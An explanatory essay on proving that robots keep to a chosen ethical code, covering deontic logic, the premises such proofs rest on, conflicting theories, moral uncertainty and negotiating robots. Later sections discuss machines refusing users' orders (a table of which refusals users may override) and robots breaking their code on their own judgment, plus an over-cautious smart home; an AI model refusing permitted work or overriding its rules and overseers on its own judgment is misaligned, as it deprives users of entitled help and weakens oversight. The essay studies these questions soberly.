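# Guaranteeing ethical behaviour in robots: what a guarantee can mean relative to a chosen theory and code

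## What a guarantee of ethical behaviour would say

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways without a person deciding each step. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and it covers software as well as robots. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 such systems. Some researchers in the field want a mathematical proof that a robot will keep to an ethical code, rather than just a good record of conduct.

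Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, asked how people can know in advance that a robot will stay within the code its human overseers selected. They proposed letting a robot act only when there is a proof that the act is permissible. The proof is worked out in a deontic logic the overseers have chosen, meaning a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. They had hospitals and battlefields in mind, and in their worked example two robots are in charge of patients in intensive care.

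Bringsjord and colleagues chose logic partly because machines in 2006 could not work directly from rules in plain English, and they expected that to last for the foreseeable future. That reason is weaker now that developers train language models on written principles. But Drechsler and Plump (2026) point out in *Formal Raising* that such training is statistical, so it can strongly discourage an act and still leave some probability that the act occurs. A proof would rule the act out altogether, at least within the system that the proof describes. The case for a formal code therefore now rests much more on what people can prove from it than on whether a machine can read an informal one.

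Many machines have moral consequences but aren't candidates for this kind of proof. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor starts with ethical-impact agents, which merely affect people for good or ill, as a digital watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a warning device alerts a pilot who is too near the ground. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to their situation. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and Moor's main example is normal adult humans.

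An engineer can prove that a cash machine never pays out the wrong sum, and the proof need not mention right or wrong, because the designers settled the ethics beforehand. The 2006 proposal is about explicit agents, which contain the ethical code and reason from it. The border between these two kinds of machine is not sharp. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe DAISY, a prototype triage assistant that applies clinicians' rules to vital signs and symptoms, then suggests diagnoses and referrals to a human clinician. It reasons from explicit rules, but the rules are about medicine, so it probably belongs with the cash machine. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, complain that nobody has found a formal property that defines Moor's categories, which makes it hard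 to write a specification for an ethical machine.

### Theories, principles and codes

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Act utilitarianism, for example, would require giving a hospital patient the dose of painkiller that leaves the people affected happiest overall. A principle is a single general claim, such as "do no harm", which counts against giving a patient a drug she is allergic to. An ethical code is a set of rules for a particular domain. A code for hospital robots would class each ward procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in given circumstances. It might forbid withholding pain relief after surgery, for example. Bringsjord and colleagues used "code" loosely in 2006, for whole theories as well as ward rules. The 2023 paper, which Bringsjord co-wrote, separates choosing a theory from choosing a code that falls under it.

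Four families of ethical theory recur in this literature. In utilitarian theories, whether an act is right depends on how it affects people's well-being. In duty-based, or deontological, theories, it depends on whether the act fits certain moral rules or duties. In virtue theories, it depends on the character the agent shows in acting. In divine-command theories, an act is right or wrong because God commands or forbids it.

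Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the first three theories with a woman on the subway who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man. The utilitarian approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, the deontologist because people have a duty to help others in distress, and the virtue theorist because she showed benevolence and courage. The theories do not always agree. Bringsjord and colleagues did not favour any of them and allowed overseers to mix them, with utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and deontological ones for mercy killing.

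Whatever the theory, its verdicts have to come out in the same few words before a deontic logic can use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional scheme, which takes "obligatory" as basic and defines the rest from it. Writing O for "it is obligatory that":

- p is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory (¬O¬p);
- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (O¬p);
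- p is optional when neither p nor its opposite is obligatory.

Obligation behaves formally much like necessity, except that whatever is necessary is also true, whereas people and machines can violate obligations. "The robot ought to bring the drug" does not imply that it will, so a guarantee has to establish that the robot will do what it ought to do.

### The two conditions

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proofs that a robot meets two conditions. Under the permissible-only condition, the robot takes only permissible actions. Under the obligation condition, it performs every relevant action that is obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions, such as when two patients need the same robot at the same moment.

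A ward robot that never moves meets the permissible-only condition, because it takes no actions and therefore no impermissible ones. But if the code makes it obligatory to bring a patient her pain relief at eight o'clock, the robot fails the obligation condition because it doesn't bring it.

This result depends on what the code counts as an action. By the definitions above, if giving the drug is obligatory, then not giving it is forbidden. If the code lists "withholding the drug" as an action, the motionless robot performs that action at eight and breaks the permissible-only condition as well. Bringsjord and colleagues treat withholding pain medication as something a code might forbid. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise a related objection to the proposal that machines should not act autonomously where people disagree about ethics. They argue that declining to act is also a decision and has a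 moral side. If the code leaves out omissions, builders can satisfy the permissible-only condition with a robot that does very little.

A weaker guarantee covers situations in which every option is bad. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, a software agent that ranked its available plans by the ethical principles each would violate. Its developers verified that it selected a plan violating some principle only when all the other options were worse. A robot with this guarantee can still do something its own principles count against. Drechsler and Plump's program makes a similar exception. It rejects an action that breaks a strict rule whenever some alternative breaks none, and if no such alternative exists, it reports this. "The robot always obeys its ethical policy" could therefore describe either ETHAN or a robot that meets the much stronger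 permissible-only condition.

### The guarantee as a schema

The 2006 proposal pools three sets of formulas. Call them D for the domain facts, such as the floor plan of the hospital, C for the formalised code, and G for general axioms about time, events and so on. A guarantee for a chosen action *a* then has this form:

D ∪ C ∪ G ⊢ Permissible(*a*)

The symbol ∪ combines the sets, and ⊢ means that the formula on its right can be proved from the formulas on its left.

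A small example uses all three sets. A doctor has prescribed repeated doses of morphine for a patient, with a waiting period after each dose. The domain facts are that the latest waiting period ended before the evening round began, and that the present moment is later than the start of the round. One general axiom is that "later than" is transitive: if x is later than y and y is later than z, then x is later than z. It follows that the present moment is later than the end of the waiting period. Under the code, a prescribed dose is permissible once the waiting period is over, so giving the dose now is permissible.

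The proof is valid, and would be even if the dose killed the patient. The formulas imply good conduct on the ward only if five premises hold.

1. The code is the right one. The morphine rule makes no mention of the patient's breathing, and perhaps it should.
2. The formalisation is faithful. A programmer who renders "once the waiting period is over" as "once some waiting period is over" has written a formula that licenses a second dose a minute after the first.
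3. The world model is true. If a nurse gave an extra dose by hand and did not record it, a new waiting period is running and the robot's domain facts are false.
4. The decision component is correct. A faulty prover could accept an invalid step, or the robot's program could release the action before the prover has finished.
5. The machine does what the decision component decided. A worn pump might deliver twice the dose.

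A guarantee of ethical behaviour is conditional. Drechsler and Plump say that their own system's guarantees hold "relative to the chosen specification and world model", and they do not claim to prove "the correct ethics". In their example, an assistant puts misleading emotional pressure on a user. If the layer that describes the conversation in symbols labels the pressure as non-manipulative, the reasoner will approve it without making a logical error.

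Mistakes in the premises can also make a robot too cautious. Nallur and colleagues consider a smart home governed by the doctrine of double effect, which allows an agent to cause harm as a side effect of preventing something worse, but not to intend the harm. The house should turn on its lights so that people can evacuate at night. If the engineers have recorded the electricity use as both harmful and intended, the doctrine forbids turning on the lights, and the household has to evacuate in the dark.

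Work on AI safety in general has arrived at much the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which provides assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the model. This division is coarser than the five premises, because the specification covers both the choice of code and its translation into formulas. The definition also allows probabilistic guarantees, and it is useful to think of the premises in terms of probability too. If each of the five had a one in a hundred chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as five in a hundred, even if the proof is flawless. If a premise is false, the proof no longer gives any reason to expect that harm will be avoided, though harm may not follow.

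### Proof, model checking and testing

Bringsjord and colleagues saw two ways to establish that software deserves trust. It can be tested inductively, by observing its behaviour on test cases, or verified deductively, by proving that it will behave as expected. They preferred proof because a robot that has passed every trial so far can still misbehave on the next one.

Model checking falls between the two. It automatically searches every possible run of a model of the system for one in which the desired property fails. A deductive proof can cover infinitely many cases in one argument, but model checking needs a finite number of states, so Louise Dennis, in her part of the 2023 paper, allows that it is at one level a kind of testing. It still examines every run of the model, which no ordinary test programme can do. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making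 in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, also applied the search to the agent's actual program. That removes any mismatch between program and model, but the search is typically much slower.

The logical objection to testing is sound, but it also applies to part of the schema. Nobody can deduce from axioms that the ward's records are complete or that the pump is accurate; people have to check. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm for grasping debris in orbit. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, verified the design statically and added monitors to check the requirements during operation. Trials on a physical testbed then exposed gaps between requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do.

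Proof, then, works best on the decision component, and testing works best on the world model and the moving parts. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) thought it unrealistic to formally verify a complete, complex system, though engineers can prove things about its core parts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. Even Bringsjord has shifted his position somewhat. He and his three co-authors agree in the 2023 paper that testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after deployment are "currently essential". None of these methods settles whether the ethical code is the right one. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that anyone can score an image classifier against the fact of whether a picture shows a giraffe, while the existence of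 objective moral values is disputed.

### Choices, beliefs and outcomes

Two guarantees can be based on the same code and still cover different things. Dennis and colleagues wrote the most ambitious promise as □¬bad, meaning that at every future moment nothing bad is the case. They replaced it with □B¬bad, where B stands for what the agent believes, and a belief is an entry in the agent's store of information about its situation. They gloss the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is stronger than this gloss, because it requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, and an agent with no information either way would fail it. They also describe a property of the agent's choices, which is that it never deliberately takes an option it believes to be unsafe.

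On the ward, a good choice, a belief that all is well and a harmless outcome can easily occur without one another. If a nurse has given morphine without recording it, the robot can choose well given its beliefs, believe throughout that all is well, and still harm the patient. If the robot gives what its records show to be an overdose, but the vial contains salt water, the outcome is harmless, but the guarantee should have excluded the choice. If the robot finds a patient already injured by someone else, it comes to believe that something bad has happened, though it has made no bad choice.

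Dennis and colleagues verified an agent's decisions rather than their outcomes, checking the decisions under every possible combination of incoming information. They considered it impossible to verify an autonomous system exhaustively together with its environment. Any promise about the real world would rest on assumptions so deep in the model that even the modellers might miss them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a guarantee about outcomes as a world model represents them, and requires that model to cover all the system's potential future effects that matter to the specification.

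The value of a guarantee about choices depends partly on the ethical theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a man who means to deceive a colleague about the shortest way to work but, being misinformed, tells her the truth. A Kantian considers his action wrong despite its good result, because he intended to deceive her. To a Kantian, then, a proof about the robot's choices covers most of what matters. A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual consequences will say that the robot with the incomplete records did wrong, and will want to know how often the records are incomplete.

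## Choosing the ethical theory and the code

A robot's overseers have to choose a code before anyone can prove that the robot keeps to it. In the 2023 paper by Nallur and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu describe a method that begins with this choice. Their worry is that any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent all at once is dangerous. Their solution is a procedure they call The Four Steps:

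1. Pick an ethical theory, then a code for the robot's domain that falls under it. They give the Nuremberg Code and the US laws of war as examples of codes.
2. Automate the reasoning, so that a program can work out proofs about what the code permits, forbids and requires.
3. Build this reasoning into the robot's operating system, so that all the robot's software has to comply with it.
4. Put the result into a working robot, whose actions are then the conclusions of proofs that a checker can verify.

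Bringsjord and Govindarajulu illustrate the steps with an imaginary freight company that wants autonomous robots in its train yards. The company picks the doctrine of double effect. A runaway train is about to destroy five robots, and another robot can flip a switch so that the train destroys only one. Losing the one is a side effect of saving the five, so the robot flips the switch. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think that, given the money and the talent, governments could require systems like this of companies that transport goods and people.

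Bringsjord and his colleagues do not tell the company which theory to pick. They have worked with most of the main families of Western ethical theory, are trying the method on Confucian ethics, and say it can handle any credible theory or code. Bringsjord himself prefers divine command theory. But a usable theory must meet two requirements. It must sort acts or states of affairs into categories such as obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and someone must be able to write it in a formal language that can also express what agents believe and intend. The method is therefore neutral only between theories that can be formalised in a logic, and some philosophers deny that morality can be formalised this way.

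### Theories that contradict each other

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu formalised the main ethical theories and report that these theories are "pairwise inconsistent", meaning that any two of them contradict each other somewhere.

Suppose a dying patient asks a ward robot whether he will live until spring. An act utilitarian may hold that the robot ought to say yes, because the lie would comfort him and hurt nobody. A strict duty-based theory forbids all lies. If engineers load both theories into the robot, it can prove that the lie is both obligatory and forbidden. In standard deontic logic, no act can be both, so the robot has a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the robot could also prove that smothering the patient is permissible. Conflicts within a single code cause the same problem.

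The overseers can try to prevent the theories from overlapping by assigning each its own subject, as Bringsjord and colleagues did with painkiller doses and mercy killing. But a large dose of morphine can both relieve pain and hasten death, and then both theories apply. Somebody has to write a further rule for such cases, because neither theory supplies one.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, avoid the contradiction by applying the utilitarian demand for the most well-being only to acts that already satisfy two duty-based principles. The result is consistent, though few utilitarians would recognise it as their theory. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hope to build on a minimal selection from the theories, but they admit that their solution is "currently insufficiently developed" for them to recommend it.

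### One program with two codes

The small program by Drechsler and Plump clearly shows how much depends on the choice of code. In their approach, Formal Raising, they write selected moral values as properties that a machine can check, and use them both throughout an AI system's development and when the system selects actions. Each property has a priority number and a test for whether an action violates it, and some are marked as strict.

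Strict properties aside, the program compares two actions by counting the properties each one violates, one priority level at a time, starting with the highest. At the first level where the counts differ, it ranks the action with fewer violations above the other and ignores all lower levels. If the counts are equal at every level, it reports that the code does not decide between the two actions.

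In their main example, an attacker asks where a certain person is. The program has two candidate actions:

| | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | violated | satisfied |
| Truthfulness | satisfied | violated |

Drechsler and Plump give protection of life priority 100 and truthfulness priority 50. Telling the truth violates protection of life once and giving false information doesn't violate it, so the program selects the false information. Nobody had to write an exception that allows lying to save a life. The program also records that the lie violated truthfulness, so an overseer can see the violation.

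Suppose another institution swaps the numbers, so that truthfulness has priority 100 and protection of life has 50. At level 100, telling the truth now has no violations and giving false information has one, so the program tells the attacker where to find the victim.

The institution has changed two entries in a table but not the comparison procedure. Engineers could prove that the first version never selects an action when the declared priorities favour an available alternative. The same proof works for the second version, so the guarantee is just as valid.

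Drechsler and Plump use the numbers only to fix an order, so priorities of 51 and 50 would give the same decision as 100 and 50. The list of candidate actions matters much more. If the robot could refuse to answer, and refusing violated neither property, both versions would refuse. The choice between these two codes makes a difference only when every available action violates at least one property.

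### Relativity and moral relativism

The proofs about the attacker are relative only in that each establishes which act to select given certain priorities. People can build robots this way without accepting moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or an outlook, and that there is no further fact about which outlook is right.

Proofs in geometry also depend on their axioms. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees under Euclid's axioms, and to something else under other axioms. Someone who believes physical space has one definite geometry can accept both theorems. Likewise, a moral realist, who believes there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, can accept both proofs about the attacker and still hold that the second code is wrong. Neither proof is evidence about whether the second code is wrong, because each takes its code as given.

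*Incoherent by Design* (2026), a study of moral consistency in language models, similarly separates the question of whether a model applies its adopted framework coherently from the question of which framework it should adopt. It also cites the Moral Machine experiment, which found that people's moral judgements vary systematically between cultures. This variation does not by itself establish relativism, since people in different places have also disagreed about factual matters such as what causes disease.

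A realist even has a reason to want proofs relative to a code. If a hospital's code is wrong, working out what follows from it is a good way to find the error, preferably before the robot is used on the ward. Drechsler and Plump say that verification makes ethical debate "testable, not unnecessary".

### Ethical behaviour or code compliance

A gang of burglars could write a code for its robot under which picking a lock is permissible when the owners are out and obligatory when there is jewellery inside. The gang could then follow all Four Steps and prove that its robot performs all obligatory actions and only permissible ones. One might object that the gang has proved code compliance, which nobody should call ethical behaviour.

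This is correct as a point about the proof. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could answer that they meant their method only for credible codes, but then something other than the proof has to establish that a code is credible.

Kim and colleagues want machines to use principles that are "independently justified", meaning justified by ethical theory and not by what people happen to do or approve of. Their main reason is the gap between "is" and "ought", which means that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist and misogynistic remarks. Training a machine on the opinions of moral philosophers would not be safe either. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant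 factors as other people's.

The first of their three principles is generalisation. An agent who acts for certain reasons must be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with those reasons could act the same way while the reasons still applied. For an agent *a* with reasons C and action A, they write this as:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", and C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that *x* takes the reasons C to justify doing A. Their example is a shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails the test. The burglars' code fails similarly, because owners would buy better locks.

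The test also applies to less malicious plans. Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance wants it to use its siren on every trip, emergency or not, so that it arrives sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens. Ethical theory determines which proposition to test, and evidence about drivers shows whether it is true. The other two principles are the restricted utilitarian principle and respect for autonomy, which rules out interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.

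A guarantee based on a code that has passed such tests is worth more than the burglars' guarantee. However, Kim and colleagues present their principles as necessary conditions for ethical conduct and do not claim that the list is complete. They also decline to defend the principles in the paper, and refer readers to the philosophical literature. Their proposal therefore moves the unproved premise from the code to the principles behind it. That is still useful, because three general principles are easier to scrutinise than a long list of ward rules.

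*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes a different test from the philosopher Derek Leben, who would judge a moral theory by its internal consistency and by how effectively it promotes cooperative behaviour. Utilitarianism, libertarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics are all internally consistent, so the choice between them depends mostly on cooperation. That criterion would count against the burglars if it includes cooperation with their victims, but it may not if it includes only cooperation among themselves, since burglars may cooperate well with each other.

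Could the robot do some of this checking? In 2011 the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst sketched a robot that reasons about its own moral reasoning. It has one module containing the axioms of an early deontic logic, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, and seven further modules with different background logics. A supervising module combines the axioms with each background logic in turn, then uses theorem provers and programs that search for counterexamples to see which formulas follow. It rejects a combination if any of these three is provable:

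- whatever is the case is obligatory;
- whatever is obligatory is the case;
- if it is obligatory that either A or B, then A is obligatory or B is obligatory.

It also requires a fourth formula to be provable: if A is obligatory, then not-A isn't. Only one of the seven logics passed. The test is worthwhile because, for example, a robot that could prove the first formula could also prove that anything it did was its duty. But Lokhorst chose the four criteria, so the robot applies a standard that a human gave it. The criteria concern the logic of obligation and not the content of the code, so a carefully formalised burglars' code could pass them all.

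### Whether morality fits into a code

All of this assumes that some code could be right. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but perhaps not if you learn that she stole it from a library. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying a moral code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however subtle the code is.

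Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons in 2015 on the grounds that machines can't exercise moral judgement. They argued that a machine could do so only if people could reduce moral judgement to a list of principles, and that people can't. They pointed out that someone who isn't a particularist can agree. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought every rule of conduct needed exceptions, and W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, left conflicts between them to the considered opinion of the person facing them.

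Drechsler and Plump's illustrative priorities put protection of life at 100 and respect for autonomy at 70. Suppose a fully informed patient refuses a blood transfusion that she needs to survive. If the engineers count withholding the blood as endangering her life, the program ranks transfusing her against her will above respecting her refusal. Suppose they then put autonomy above life, and a fully informed visitor with a dangerous infection decides to walk through the cancer ward. The program now ranks letting him through above stopping him. The engineers could deal with both cases by adding a finer property about people's right to refuse treatment for themselves, but McDowell predicts that such refinements will never be finished. Drechsler and Plump accept that a single fixed order may be too rigid and suggest priorities that vary with context.

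One reply to Purves and his co-authors is that a machine might learn moral judgement from examples, without anyone listing the principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention attempts to approximate particularism with neural networks. This reply may well defeat the claim that machines need a code, but without formulas for the code, there are no premises from which to prove that an act is permissible. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reject the reply. They hold that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics, because ethical principles are statements, and people must apply them to circumstances that no past data contain.

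Someone who wants a guarantee can also grant most of the objection and narrow the task. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, but that limited moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less. The 2023 paper records many disagreements among its contributors, but they all accept that ethical reasoning adequate for many applications can be formalised. A code for giving morphine on a ward has to be right about that task, but doesn't need to settle what to do about stolen library books. This is probably the best reply available, though the guarantee lapses when the robot meets something outside the domain.

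Rules may be worth having even when they occasionally give the wrong answer. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law require automating it. Fixed rules let people know in advance what to expect, which is hard to achieve with even wise case-by-case judgement. Particularists can accept this. As Kim and colleagues observe, they readily grant that people use rules in moral reasoning, and rule-based theories need not apply one rule to every situation.

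A machine without moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes than a person with it. For example, a tired soldier with sound judgement might attack the wrong target one time in ten, and a machine one time in fifty. Purves and his co-authors concede that something like this could happen, but answer that a soldier should also act for the right reasons, which a machine can't do. They allow that a large enough improvement in conduct could outweigh this. Their answer bears on whether to deploy the machine, but doesn't affect a guarantee about which actions it takes.

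### When the overseers are unsure which theory is right

In their 2020 book on moral uncertainty, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argued that people should treat doubts about moral theories much as they treat doubts about facts. Where several theories score the options on a common scale, you multiply each theory's score for an option by your confidence in that theory and add up the results. The total is the option's expected choiceworthiness, and you choose the option with the highest total.

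Take the dying patient who asks about the spring. Suppose the overseers are 60% confident in a duty-based theory that forbids lying and 40% confident in act utilitarianism, and they score the options like this:

| | Duty-based theory (60%) | Utilitarianism (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Tell the comforting lie | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

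With these scores, the robot tells the truth. But the 0 to 10 scale for utilitarianism is arbitrary. An engineer could have used 0 to 20 without changing the theory, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. The lie would then have an expected score of 0.4 × 20 = 8, against 6 for the truth, and the robot would lie. The decision flips once the engineer multiplies the utilitarian scores by more than 1.5, and neither theory includes an exchange rate between its scores and the other's that the engineer could use to set the scale.

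For theories whose scores have no common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord proposed stretching or shrinking each theory's scores until they all have the same variance. If the engineer does this over the two options here, the theories have equal amounts at stake, so the robot follows the more probable one and tells the truth. But a theory on which the lie is a catastrophe then gets no more weight than one on which it is trivial. For theories that only rank the options, they recommend a voting rule that gives an option points according to how many others it beats. Drechsler and Plump's priorities also give only an order, so multiplying their 100 by a confidence of 60% would produce a meaningless number.

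Engineers can still prove that, given these confidences, scores and scale, no available act has a higher expected choiceworthiness than the one the robot chooses. This falls far short of the permissible-only condition, because when the robot tells the truth, its overseers think there is a 40% chance that it is acting wrongly.

A more cautious design would let the robot act only when every theory the overseers take seriously permits the act. With these two theories, the robot would have no permitted option. The duty-based theory forbids the lie, and act utilitarianism forbids everything except the lie, because the lie has the best consequences. Act utilitarianism forbids even silence if the patient would find it less comforting.

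### Who selects the code

In the Four Steps, the organisation that deploys the robot chooses the theory and the code. Vivek Nallur, who led the 2023 paper, doubts that picking one theory at the start can work, because more than one principle usually applies in real cases. He discusses a system called HERA, which implements several ethical principles and lets a human user pick one. He objects that this leaves open what the robot would do by itself. He would have the machine store the preferences of the people its decisions affect and follow the principle they prefer for that kind of case.

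In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) describe robots that negotiate for their users. Following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, they divide the ethical code into "hard ethics", the rules from authorities that bind every robot, and "soft ethics", the individual user's preferences. Users state their preferences in an app by grading dispositions, such as giving precedence to elderly people.

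In their airport example, two robots are pushing passengers in wheelchairs, and the lift has room for only one of them at a time. One passenger, Alice, has an injured leg. The other, Bob, is elderly and his flight is about to board. Alice has given elderly people a grade of 2, injured people 3, and people in an emergency 5.

Bob's robot starts by disclosing that he is elderly. By Alice's grades, this scores 2 and her own injury scores 3, so her robot refuses to give way. It then discloses her injury, and Bob's robot also refuses. Bob's robot adds that he is about to miss his flight. By Alice's grades, Bob's claim now scores 2 + 5 = 7, more than her 3, so her robot gives way.

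Memon and colleagues found that, on real robots, the negotiators reached agreement in more than 73% of scenarios, taking 0.67 seconds on average. If the negotiators don't agree, the robots fall back on a rule such as first come, first served.

This procedure avoids the problem of scales. Alice's robot judges both claims by Alice's grades, and Bob's robot uses Bob's, so neither has to work out how many of Alice's points are worth one of Bob's. The drawback is that the robots sometimes fail to agree.

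*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for a single robot when several people want its help at once. In the paper's example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when the elderly Bob asks the way to a pharmacy. Alice's claim outscores Bob's by 7 to 2 on her grades and by 8 to 4 on his, so the robot stays with her. In simulation, it responded within 1.5 seconds.

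An offer succeeds under their rule when the other person's grades rank it above that person's own claim. If both users are generous, the outcome can depend on the order of the offers. Suppose Alice's only claim is an injury and Bob's is his age, and each grades the other's condition higher. Whichever claim the robot puts forward first will then succeed. A selfish user who gives 5 to all her own conditions and 1 to everyone else's, on the other hand, will rarely have to give way. Reichert and colleagues have the robot check some claimed emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but nobody can check whether a user's grades are sincere.

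The users haven't selected the whole code, either, because in both systems a company decides which dispositions appear in the app. Reichert and colleagues use grades from 1 to 5, so a user who thinks order of arrival is the only fair rule can't express that. Engineers could prove that the robot follows the negotiation procedure and never breaks the hard rules, but this wouldn't prove that the right person got the lift.

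### Breaking the code for good reasons

People sometimes break rules to help someone, and most of us are glad that they do. Nallur thinks machines may need this ability too, because in some situations every principled decision may conflict with human instincts. He works on robots for elder care, including telepresence robots, which follow a resident with a camera and microphone so that relatives and carers can be present from a distance. Suppose the code forbids switching the camera on in a bedroom. If a resident went into hers, fell with a crash and stopped answering, a carer would look in, but a robot following the code would keep its camera off.

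Nallur accepts that a mechanism able to ignore one way of reasoning could ignore all of them. He regards this as a matter of degree, which can help people decide how much autonomy a machine should have. The guarantee, though, depends largely on whether the code includes the reasons for breaking the rule. If the engineers include them, for instance as "unless the resident may be hurt", the robot that switches on its camera is following the code, and a proof that it takes only permissible actions is still possible. Otherwise, the robot is breaking the code, and that proof is no longer possible.

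A more common case is a machine that has to choose between its rules and its user. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that machines should sometimes refuse orders, provided they give their reasons. A robot guide dog should not step into the road on command if a car is running the red light. Refusals of this kind help the robot keep to its code. But Slavkovik and her co-authors also think that machines can be wrong and that people should often have the last word, depending on the reason for the refusal:

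| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

One of their examples is a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn until the passenger, who needs to get to a hospital, forces it to. They regard machines as tools that extend people's will, so a person may make a machine violate a norm as long as the person understands that this will happen and accepts liability for it.

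Slavkovik and colleagues also describe an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so would be immoral. Under their table, the user can override an ethical refusal, so a fraudster who accepted liability could apparently have the emails sent, unless the engineers had classed the recipients' losses as a danger to the surroundings. Accepting liability determines who should pay afterwards but does not prevent the fraud. If users can override refusals in this way, engineers can prove at most that the robot takes only permissible actions unless an authorised user has insisted on something else.

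The engineers can limit the damage by dividing the code into rules that a user may override and strict rules that nobody may. The strict properties in Drechsler and Plump's program could serve as the second group. The engineers could then prove that no user's order will make the robot break a strict rule when it has an alternative that breaks none. Letting users override another rule makes the robot more responsive to them, but removes that rule from the unconditional part of the guarantee.

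## Writing the code in formal logic

Once the overseers have selected a code, somebody has to rewrite it as formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues expected philosophers to deliver the code in English, as a set of principles like those in ethics textbooks. The programmers need a formal language with a grammar for building formulas, rules for proving one formula from others, and a semantics, which specifies when each formula is true. They also need a vocabulary for the domain, which in a hospital would include predicates such as Patient, Medication and Surgical-Procedure. These predicates have no ethical content but appear in almost every rule.

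Even a short rule can be hard to translate. Take "If the patient is in pain, the robot must give her a painkiller", and write p for "the patient is in pain" and g for "the robot gives her a painkiller". Two formulas look like reasonable translations:

- p → Og (if she is in pain, it is obligatory that the robot gives the painkiller);
- O(p → g) (it is obligatory that, if she is in pain, the robot gives the painkiller).

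Suppose she is in pain. The robot can prove Og from the first formula but not from the second, because O(p → g) only describes how things ought to be, and perhaps she ought not to be in pain at all. A robot with the second formula could therefore leave her in pain without being able to prove that it should do something. The English sentence fits both formulas, so the programmer has to choose between them.

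### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system for reasoning with O is standard deontic logic. It has three axioms:

- **A1.** Every tautology of ordinary logic holds, such as "the robot gives the drug or it doesn't".
- **A2.** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it is obligatory that p implies q, then if p is obligatory, so is q.
- **A3.** Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its opposite is not.

It also has two rules of inference. *Modus ponens* allows inferring q from p and p → q. The other rule allows inferring Op from p, but only when p is provable from the logic alone. Without that restriction, a robot that had spilled a patient's medicine could infer that it ought to have done so.

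One can picture the semantics using ideal situations, in which everything is as it ought to be. Op is true when p holds in all the ideal situations, and p is permissible when it holds in at least one. A3 then amounts to the assumption that at least one ideal situation exists.

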